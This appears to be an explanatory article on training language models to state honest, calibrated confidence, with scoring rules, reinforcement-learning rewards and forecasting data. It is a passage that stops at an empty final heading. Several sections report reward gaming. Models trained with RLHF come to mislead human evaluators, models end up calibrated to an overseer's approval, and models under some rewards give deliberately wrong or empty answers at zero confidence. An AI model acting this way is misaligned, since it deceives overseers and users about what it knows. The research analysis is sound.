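# Training honest uncertainty where the overseer has no ground truth

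## What is honest uncertainty, and why is it hard to train without an answer key?

Calibration training teaches a machine learning model to state how likely its answers are to be correct. It is mostly used on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks. These models often produce fluent falsehoods, so readers need to know how far to trust each sentence. A probability, such as 90 percent for one answer and 55 percent for another, is the most exact way to show this. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, extra training on elementary mathematics problems, after which it gave reasonably accurate probabilities for its own answers.

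That worked because anyone can find the right answer to an elementary mathematics problem. This sort of training needs an overseer with an answer key. The overseer is the people who set a model's training rewards, or the grading system that acts for them. A question is checkable if the overseer can mark an answer to it right or wrong during training. Many of the questions people most want to ask a capable AI system are uncheckable. Lin and colleagues mention economic forecasts and open problems in science and mathematics. No one yet knows what could replace the answer key for such questions, and that depends first on what makes a stated probability a good one.

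### Calibration, discrimination and honesty

A forecaster is calibrated if claims given 70 percent probability are true about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

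A forecaster can have either without the other. For example, three people might forecast rain over the same 100 days, 30 of which are wet. The last column shows the Brier score, an average penalty for which lower is better.

| Forecaster | What they say | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 30% every day | Yes | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Informed | 60% on 40 days (24 wet), 10% on 60 days (6 wet) | Yes | 0.79 | 0.15 |
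| Overconfident | 100% on the same 40 days, 0% on the other 60 | No | 0.79 | 0.22 |

Someone who knows only the base rate, the overall frequency of rain, can say 30 percent every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but that forecast is useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. The overconfident forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones exactly as well as the informed one, but exaggerates so much that they score worse than the person who knows only the base rate. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) gives the formula for the average score, which is miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the score of someone who always states the base rate. For the informed forecaster that is 0 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.15, and for the overconfident one 0.07 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.22.

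Calibration error alone can therefore be seriously misleading. In Resin's case study of seven image classifiers, one recalibration method cut average miscalibration by more than 90 percent on a 100-class image dataset, while accuracy fell from 77.5 to 48.3 percent. Language models show a milder version of this problem. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) examined 842 questions, 28 percent of which small Qwen2.5 models had answered correctly. The models' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037. Agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question had a higher ECE, 0.070, but twice the discrimination and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it clustered near the base rate.

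Honest uncertainty requires more than calibration. The model's stated probability must also match what its own information supports, whatever the overseer would like or expect to hear. Suppose the informed forecaster in the table kept the 60 and 10 percent judgements private and announced 30 percent every day. The forecaster would still be perfectly calibrated, but the announcements would misreport what the forecaster had to go on. Lin and colleagues make the related point that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. In its published guidance, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks for this stricter honesty. It wants Claude to avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has", and to hold calibrated views even where these conflict with the positions of official scientific or government bodies.

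Whether a given model has one stable degree of confidence to report is partly a question for experiments. Ghosh and colleagues asked their models for confidence in several formats, and the answers barely correlated across formats. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. In about a quarter of those cases, the same model declined to answer when a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost two. These were small models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, but the result is a reason to treat a stated number as a measurement that may fail.

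### The Brier score by hand

The Brier score began as a remedy for gaming among weather forecasters. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that under the usual grading schemes a forecaster could be drawn into "playing the system" and forecast something other than what he expected. The proposed remedy was a penalty that leaves nothing to gain from this. For a yes-or-no claim the modern form is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. (Brier's original adds the same term for the "no" side, which doubles every figure.)

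Take a claim that, on the model's information, has a 0.7 chance of being true. A report of p then carries an expected penalty of 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p². Three possible reports give:

- 0.7: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21
- 0.5: 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.25
- 1.0: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30

A report of 0.7 has the lowest expected penalty. If q is the forecaster's true belief and p is the reported probability, the expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term depends only on how much the forecaster knows, and the second is zero only when the report equals the belief. Because of the first term, a good score on hard questions can look poor. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models' stated confidence on four-choice questions, uses a baseline of 0.1875, the average penalty for a model that guesses at random and reports 25 percent confidence.

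Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting their true belief. Many rules qualify, including the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. All of them give the same incentive to report true beliefs, but the choice among them still matters in practice. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained language models with five different proper rules and got models that differed in calibration and in the structure of their errors.

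Many natural-looking payment schemes don't pay people most for reporting their true confidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired students to judge whether AI-written programs were correct. They paid $9 for a right verdict and $1 for a wrong one at 100 percent confidence, $4 for a right verdict and $2 for a wrong one at 75 percent, and $2 for "unsure". A student who is 70 percent sure expects $6.60 from claiming certainty, $3.40 from claiming 75 percent and $2 from answering "unsure". The researchers knowingly chose this scheme to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the resulting confidence figures as true probabilities.

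### Without an outcome there is no score

Nobody can compute the penalty (p − y)² without knowing y, so when nobody can supply y, the argument for honest reporting no longer applies. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, even studying the model closely does not solve this problem.

Suppose a model assigns a 70 percent probability to each of 1,000 claims. In one possible world 700 of the claims are true, and in another 400 are. The claims, the stated probabilities, the model's reasoning and its internal workings are identical in both. Any procedure that examines only these things must return the same estimate of calibration error in both worlds, although the true error is 0 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The estimate is therefore off by at least 0.15 in at least one of them. Neither more computing power nor a second model acting as judge helps, unless the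 judge has access to true labels.

Wang claims in the abstract that self-evaluation without labels gives "exactly zero information" about calibration, which is stronger than a worst-case theorem can support. The proof treats every relation between confidence and truth as possible. Someone can learn something from unlabelled answers if they have good reason to rule out most of these relations, for example because similar models have been overconfident by a steady amount on similar questions. Wang accepts that access to a model's internals can help in this way, if it narrows the possibilities to a small family. In training, any substitute for the answer key therefore has to rest on an assumption that connects what the overseer can see with what is true, and the overseer can test that assumption only on questions that have labels.

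### When the overseer's verdict takes the place of the truth

The obvious shortcut for an overseer without an answer key is to use its own opinions as y. Suppose the earlier claim, which is true with probability 0.7, has a 0.95 probability of being accepted by the overseer, perhaps because it sounds right. The expected penalty under the Brier score is then 0.95 × (1 − p)² + 0.05 × p², which is 0.0475 for a report of 0.95 and 0.11 for the honest report of 0.7. The scoring rule is still strictly proper, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its best estimate of whatever is used as y, here the overseer's approval. A model trained this way ends up calibrated to the overseer instead of the world, and the training records look excellent because the overseer does agree with 95 percent of the claims given 95 percent.

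*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a general formula for the fraction of answers that people mark correct. If they accept a share s of true answers and a share a of false ones, and a fraction t of the answers is true, they mark s × t + a × (1 − t) correct. For example, when 70% of answers are true, an overseer who accepts every true answer and five in six false ones marks 95% correct. Anyone who knows s and a can solve the formula for t, so an imperfect overseer can still be useful in principle.

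The overseer's rate of accepting wrong answers, a, can rise as a model trains against it, because training rewards whatever the overseer accepts. Wen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which shifts a model towards answers that an imitation of human evaluators rates highly. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question and ten to judge each program. Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely improved. In one set-up with reading questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. If those people accepted every right answer, an overseer who kept correcting with the old figure would estimate 82 percent accuracy when true accuracy was 70 percent. The experiment used models of about 7 billion parameters and rewarded answers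 without stated probabilities, so it bears on calibration only by extension.

A strict overseer instead rewards a model for understating its confidence. Automatic graders often compare an answer with a list of accepted wordings. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports that, in a study of 141 answers, this exact matching rejected 42 percent of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. A model scored by such a grader would do best to report about 0.41 for a claim that is 70 percent likely to be true. Feng and colleagues also compared rules for adjusting a model's confidence. The rules that scored best by the grader's labels appeared to improve on the unadjusted confidence by 0.239 Brier points, but by human labels they were 0.103 points worse. On new questions, the human-label gap shrank to 0.017, with a margin of error that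 included zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

When the overseer is right, a model that reports its own information earns the same reward as a model that predicts the overseer's verdict. Only questions that the overseer gets wrong would distinguish the two.

### Four kinds of uncheckable question

Some questions have answers that come too late for training. A training run in 2026, for example, can't use the result of the 2028 US presidential election. As in weather forecasting, good probabilities for such questions are ones where about 70 percent of the claims given 70 percent come true. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a set of test questions that resolve in 2028 for this situation. They also allow for conditional questions, such as "if this candidate wins, will taxes rise?", which resolve to "None" when the condition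 fails, so even waiting may not produce an answer.

Other answers can be checked, but only with more work than anyone will do thousands of times, such as whether a long program works correctly on every input. The programming problems that Wen and colleagues used came with an average of 34 tests each, written by people without a time limit, whereas their own evaluators wrote between two and three simple ones. For claims of this sort, a good probability matches how often a full check would confirm them. The overseer can fully check a random sample of answers and score the model on those, but the sample has to grow as the model improves. According to Wang, if a model errs once in 1,000 answers, miscalibration of that size becomes detectable at around 1,000 checked answers.

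Some questions are beyond human ability, and more time and money would not help because no person can tell a right answer from a wrong one. For example, a new theory in fundamental physics might rest on an argument too long and strange for any physicist to follow. (In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check a formal proof.) The claim is still true or false, and a good probability is still the one that the model's evidence and reasoning support. In principle, 70 percent of the claims given a probability of 70 percent should be true, but nobody can count how many are. Calibration to the overseer does the most damage here, because the overseer's impressions are the only signal available and no later event reveals their errors.

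Finally, a question may have no fact of the matter. Competent speakers disagree about whether a man with 5,000 hairs on his head is bald, and learning more about his head would not settle the question. An answer of 50 percent is misleading because it implies that the claim is either true or false and that the speaker is unsure which. A model would do better to say that the answer is indeterminate, or to forecast how many competent speakers would say yes, which is a different question but can be checked.

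Standard practice takes a majority vote and treats the winner as the truth. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, constructed a small artificial example with an ambiguous group of items that 70 percent of annotators would put in one class and 30 percent in another. Adjusting a classifier to the majority label lowered its calibration error against that label from 3.25 to 1.11 percent, but raised its error against the actual spread of opinion from 6.26 to 9.64 percent. Several of their real cases, however, do have a right answer. Whether a mole is malignant is a matter of fact, and dermatologists who disagree over a photograph lack the evidence to settle it. An overseer who wants to reward "indeterminate" has to distinguish questions without a single right answer from those where the evidence is insufficient, or else a model can use the word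 to avoid any hard question.

### What might replace the answer key

Given Wang's result, the candidate methods are best compared by what they assume. The most conservative is to wait for outcomes and train on forecasting questions once they have resolved, which assumes that questions that resolve within months resemble those that take decades. A broader approach, transfer, is to train a model to be calibrated on checkable questions and hope that the calibration carries over to the rest. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3 stayed moderately calibrated when the type of mathematics question changed, but that change is much smaller than the one from arithmetic to unsolved science.

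An overseer can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other without knowing the outcome. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a model gives a 50 percent chance that a candidate wins and a 70 percent chance that anyone else does. These add up to more than 100 percent, so at least one is wrong, and the overseer can penalise the pair. But this is a weak test, because a forecaster who assigns 70 percent to every claim that deserves 30 percent, and 30 percent to every claim that deserves 70, always passes it.

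An overseer can also use agreement between answers as evidence. One method is to sample many answers from one model and treat the share that agree as a measure of confidence, assuming that errors vary while correct answers repeat. Another is to compare answers from different models, which helps to the extent that the models do not share the same misconceptions. Both assumptions are least reliable when a mistake is common in the text all the models learned from.

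Two other proposals are meant to get at the model's information more directly. The first uses a small classifier, called a probe, to read it from the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. This works only if something in those numbers tracks what is true rather than what people would say is true. The second has two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than either, and uses the judge's final probability as the answer. This depends on falsehoods being harder to defend than truths when a capable opponent is looking for the flaw.

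## How is calibration trained when answers can be checked?

When the overseer has an answer key, it can use a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, as the training reward. The usual method is reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model towards whichever of its answers earned higher rewards. However, most RL for reasoning rewards only accuracy, and the resulting models express high confidence in almost every answer.

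### Why a right-or-wrong reward produces overconfidence

In the standard set-up, a correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowing the answer. A model with a 10 percent chance of being right would earn 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance, so guessing always has the higher expected reward. If the model also states a confidence, that number does not affect the reward, so nothing in training keeps it from being too high.

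The same reward distorts the probability that the model produces each answer, which researchers often use as another measure of its confidence. Suppose that, given the model's information, answer A is 60 percent likely to be correct and answer B is 40 percent likely. A model that gave the two answers in those proportions would be right 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always said A would be right 60 percent of the time. Training therefore pushes the probability of saying A towards 100 percent, even though A is still only 60 percent likely to be correct.

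Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a general version of this argument in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They show that a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response. A model that varied among several correct responses would earn just as much, so their claim that every optimal model concentrates on one is too strong. They add that the model stays this concentrated after small changes to a question, even when those changes alter which answer is right.

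To measure the effect, they trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an RL algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question and compares their rewards. The model's average confidence on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training.

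ECE can fall even when overconfidence gets worse. Across five sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 49.0 to 60.4 percent and ECE, computed from the model's own answer probabilities, fell from 0.311 to 0.248. But a second measure, which covers only groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. A falling ECE during RL may just mean that accuracy has moved closer to confidence that was too high all along.

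### A reward for accuracy and honesty together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a small change, which they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is the accuracy reward minus the Brier penalty:

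R = c − (q − c)²

A correct answer given with confidence q scores 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one scores −q². At 90 percent confidence, these scores are 0.99 and −0.81. At 50 percent, they are 0.75 and −0.25.

If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true chance of success. With an honest report, the expected reward is p², which grows with p. An answer that is 60 percent likely to be right has an expected reward of 0.36, and one that is 30 percent likely has an expected reward of 0.09, so the model should give the first answer.

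Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that RLCR's reward equals the average score on a certain kind of exam. A right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer carries a penalty that makes answering worthwhile only above some confidence t. The examiner draws t at random, with low values more common than high ones (the weight on each t is 2(1 − t)), and the model answers if its stated confidence is above t. A model that overstates its confidence answers when the penalty is too harsh, and one that understates it leaves blanks where answering would have raised its expected score.

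The accuracy term is essential because, under the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score of 0 by giving blank answers with zero confidence, whereas an honest model that is 60 percent sure averages −0.24. Damani and colleagues tried this penalty as the only reward on a model they had already trained for accuracy. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, so its accuracy and calibration error were both zero.

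The accuracy term must also be large enough. Suppose the Brier penalty counts double and the model's best answer is 30 percent likely to be right. Giving that answer with 30 percent confidence has an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. They prove that the penalty must not be weighted more heavily than the accuracy reward, and report that models trained on ordinary question sets sometimes hack rewards that allow it.

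With the logarithmic score, no fixed accuracy reward fully removes the incentive for deliberate errors, because the score's penalty has no upper limit. With an accuracy reward of 1, an honest model expects to earn more from a real attempt than from a deliberate error only when it is more than about 65 percent sure. Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task of predicting the next draw from five options with unknown probabilities. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while the one trained with the Brier score reached 34.4 percent accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. On real questions, though, the logarithmic version did not collapse and reached 59.5 percent accuracy, against 62.1 for the Brier version, so training does not always produce deliberate errors even when the reward makes them optimal.

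### What the reward achieved

The main experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B, a model trained on text but not as an assistant. One version trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, the researchers removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. A second version trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table compares RLCR with the right-or-wrong reward on the same kinds of question.

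| Questions | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | Right-or-wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

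On HotpotQA, the right-or-wrong model scores as if it had given every answer 100 percent confidence. Its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate, and its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. RLCR removed nearly all of this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy.

RLCR's gain in discrimination was smaller. Assigning every HotpotQA answer a confidence of 62.1 percent, the average accuracy, would give a Brier score of 0.235, only a little worse than RLCR's 0.21. The training also graded HotpotQA answers by exact string match, and such overly strict grading rewards a model for understating its confidence.

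A separate classifier is a strong alternative to RLCR when labels are plentiful. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether the right-or-wrong model's answers were correct. Its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics, and its AUROC on mathematics was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR. However, this method needs two large models, and RLCR's advantage over it was larger on unfamiliar kinds of question.

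Most of the improvement came from the reward and little from the extra reasoning. Asking the right-or-wrong model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis still had an ECE of 0.09.

The size of the effect depends on the starting model. For OLMo-2-7B, ECE was 0.38 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.09 with RLCR, while for Qwen3-8B the figures were 0.36 and 0.23. The RLCR version of Qwen3-8B had a Brier score of 0.28, which is worse than it would have scored by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with an identical reward on factual questions, where ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5 to 35.8 percent. More recent work builds on the same formula.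 *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, adds the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

### Hard questions earn very little

Because an honest answer earns p² on average, RLCR gives almost no reward for a question the model will probably get wrong. At p = 0.1 the expected reward is 0.01, compared with 0 for a blank answer with zero confidence. Improving the model's chances from 10 to 20 percent would raise its expected reward by 0.03, while improving them from 80 to 90 percent would raise it by 0.17. Under the right-or-wrong reward, either improvement would add 0.10. RLCR therefore gives more reward for progress on questions the model can already mostly answer.

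Adding a second accuracy term fixes this. If the reward is 2c − (q − c)², the expected reward for an honest answer becomes p² + p, which is 0.11 at p = 0.1, and raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.13. The best confidence to report is still p, because the new term does not depend on q. OpenForecaster, a system for predicting world events, uses a reward of this form.

### When accuracy and calibration pull apart

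RLCR's reward is highest when a model is both accurate and honest, but training moves towards that point in many small steps and may never reach it. Ma and colleagues argue that a step that improves accuracy can worsen calibration. Their proof assumes that the model is overconfident and that it is more confident in its correct responses than in its wrong ones.

Suppose half of a model's responses to a question are right and state 95 percent confidence, while the other half are wrong and state 85 percent. Average confidence is 90 percent, but accuracy is only 50 percent. An update for accuracy makes the right responses more common. If their share rises to 60 percent, average confidence rises to 91 percent, although the model was already overconfident. An update for calibration must lower average confidence, and one way to do that is to make the wrong responses more common, because they state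 lower confidence.

Each goal has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model improves performance on that goal fastest. The inner product of the two gradients equals minus the slope of the calibration loss times the covariance between correctness and confidence. Overconfidence makes the slope positive, and the second assumption makes the covariance positive, so the inner product is negative and the gradients point partly against each other.

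This calculation overstates the conflict because it treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence. In the example, the accuracy update also shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy from 40 points to 31. And a model can lower the confidence it states after an answer without changing the answer.

Ma and colleagues designed their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), around that possibility. The accuracy reward adjusts only the reasoning and the answer, and a separate confidence reward adjusts only the stated confidence. The next table gives Qwen3-8B's averages over the five sets of mathematics problems.

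| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The right-or-wrong model reached 60.4 percent when it did not have to state a confidence, so RLCR's loss of accuracy is either 0.9 or 3.9 points, depending on the comparison. The loss was much larger on the 2024 competition problems, where RLCR scored 32.8 percent against at least 40.0. The last row is the best evidence that separating the rewards helps, since accuracy and calibration are both worse when the rewards are not separated.

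As Tan and colleagues point out, DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper score. It penalizes the absolute difference between the stated confidence, q, and a target. If the target were whether the answer was right, a model that was 70 percent sure would have an expected penalty of 0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q, which is lowest when q is 100 percent. Ma and colleagues reduce this overconfidence by mixing the share of correct responses in the group into the target. But with an even mix and a group that is right 70 percent of the time, the best report would still be 85 percent. DCPO's measured calibration is good, but its reward does not provide the guarantee that RLCR's does.

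It is also unclear how often RLCR reduces accuracy. In Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, the same Qwen3-8B model, again trained on mathematics, scored 65.3 percent with RLCR and 64.2 percent with the right-or-wrong reward. Damani and colleagues found a loss of less than one point. The conflict between gradients seems to arise in some training set-ups but not others.

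### How the training algorithm can spoil a proper score

A proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal when the forecaster's reward is the score itself, but RL algorithms often transform the score first. In its standard form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting the average is harmless, but that the division can change which reported probability earns the model the highest expected reward.

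Take an event with a true probability of 80 percent, and a group of two forecasts, 70 and 90 percent. Both are off by ten points, and their expected Brier penalties are equal:

| Forecast | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |

The higher forecast is better by 0.08 if the event happens and worse by 0.32 if it does not. The large but rare loss exactly balances the small but frequent gain, which is how the Brier score discourages exaggeration.

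Dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.04 when the event happens and 0.16 when it does not, gives the better forecast +1 and the worse one −1 in both cases. The 90 percent forecast now averages 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.6, and the 70 percent forecast averages −0.6. Training will therefore push the model towards 90 percent, although both forecasts were equally good.

In general, for large groups, the model is rewarded for reporting probabilities proportional to each outcome's true probability divided by the spread of scores under that outcome. Here the ratios are 0.8 / 0.04 = 20 for the event and 0.2 / 0.16 = 1.25 against it, which gives a target forecast of 20 / 21.25 = 94 percent. The target moves as the model learns. Once its forecasts cluster around 94 percent, the same formula gives a target of about 98 percent, so the forecast for a likely event drifts towards certainty. With more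 than two outcomes, the distortion can instead flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

The derivation assumes that every forecast in a group rests on the same evidence and faces the same outcome. In this work, the model ran separate news searches for each sampled forecast, so the evidence could differ within a group. Ye and colleagues therefore tested the effect directly by training GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to predict real events with and without the division. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all options, so it runs from 0 to 2.

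| Reward | Brier score with division | Brier score without |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The model scored 0.731 before this training, so training on a proper score with the division made its forecasts worse. They worsened mostly in calibration, and accuracy did not differ significantly. The gap in the first row is inflated because 121 of the 3,188 forecasts from the run with division were unusable and received the worst possible score, compared with 3 from the other run. Without the unusable forecasts, the gap would shrink from 0.090 to roughly 0.04. The logarithmic runs had only 10 and 13 unusable forecasts, so their gap of 0.092 is much more reliable evidence.

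Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had already found this problem for yes-or-no outcomes. Models trained with GRPO were highly overconfident, while models trained on the same logarithmic reward with two other RL algorithms, PPO and RLOO, were well calibrated. Leaving out the division fixes the problem, and Damani and colleagues also left it out when they trained with RLCR.

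### The confidence habits a model brings to training

RL can reward only what the model produces, so it cannot reward a confidence level that the model never states. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any calibration training. All three stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 percent of responses, and they tended to give the same few high values when they were wrong.

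Such habits are hard to train away because training pushes only weakly towards confidence values the model rarely states. The push towards a value equals its current probability times the difference between its expected reward and the model's average reward. Suppose an answer is 30 percent likely to be right, and the model says 95 percent in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 30 percent in the other. Saying 30 percent would score about 0.42 better on the Brier score on average, but the push towards it is only 0.001 × 0.42, or about 0.0004. If the model said each number half the time, the push would be about 0.11, which is about 250 times stronger.

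After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still adjusted its confidence too little for difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that RL shifts the model among a few confidence values it often uses, without teaching it to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their final results do not fully support this, since AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.72 before RLCR to 0.82 after.

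Their remedy is a round of supervised training before RL, in which the model learns to copy worked examples with suitable confidence values. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 40 percent of the responses to a question are right, each right one gets a target of 0.7 and each wrong one gets 0.2, so the average target across all the responses is 0.4. The training set contains equal numbers of examples for each target value, so the model practises the whole scale. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones.

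With this preparation, RLCR's average ECE on eight sets of math problems fell from 0.145 to 0.086, AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86, and accuracy rose from 65.3 to 67.2 percent. Four other RL methods for training confidence also improved at both calibration and separating right answers from wrong ones. With the preparation alone, ECE was 0.142 and accuracy was 58.5 percent, so the RL stage was still necessary.

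Guo and colleagues examined the model's internal activations at the point where it writes its confidence. Before calibration training, the model mostly gave high confidence to both right and wrong answers. After training, it gave low confidence to many wrong answers, while its internal representations stayed largely the same. They infer that the training mainly sharpens a signal the pretrained model already has and teaches the model to express it in words.

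## Can training use questions that the future will answer?

Training can use any question that events will eventually settle, much as weather forecasters can check their forecasts the next day. The model states a probability, the overseer waits, and the outcome becomes the y in the Brier score. Nobody knows the answer when the model responds, and the score depends only on the stated probability and the outcome, so the overseer cannot reward a forecast just for sounding right. People or programs still have to write the question and determine the result, usually from a news report or an official record, and they can make mistakes.

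A drawback of such questions is that training has to wait for the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026), a live training environment, trained a forecasting agent on real outcomes for eight consecutive days, with the Brier penalty as the reward, and saved a copy of the model each day to compare on the same 500 questions.

Most researchers avoid the wait by asking a language model about events that happened after its training cutoff, the date of the last text it learned from. The model then has to predict outcomes that the overseer already knows, which forecasters call backtesting. If the cutoff was in January, an overseer can ask the model in December about an election held in June and mark the answer at once.

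In an early RL experiment, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 resolved forecasting questions and 100,000 synthetic ones. According to Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, the model matched the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 with half the calibration error.

### Turning news into questions

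Prediction markets, where people bet on events, have too few questions for large-scale training. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, made their own from the news to train OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model. They collected 248,321 articles that five English-language outlets published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model drafted three questions per article, each with background, rules for settling it, and a short answer copied from the article. A typical question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. A second language model and simple filters then discarded 93 percent of the drafts.

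| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| First drafts | 744,963 |
| The article clearly settles the question, which looks ahead | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| No leaked answers | 150,500 |
| No numerical answers | 62,279 |
| Resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

Over 40 percent of the questions selected as the best from their article contained the answer. The second model rewrote or rejected about nine in ten of these, and a text search caught the rest. Training on 30,000 unfiltered drafts made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions that did not reveal their answers improved its forecasting, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it more.

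The model also needs recent information. Chandak and colleagues avoided live search engines, because even a search restricted by date can return pages that were edited later, and the ranking of its results can reflect what happened. Instead, they used fixed monthly snapshots of news sites and gave the model up to five short extracts, all published at least a month before the question resolved. These extracts raised accuracy by 9 to 18 percent across the models they tried.

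### Three rewards and what they produced

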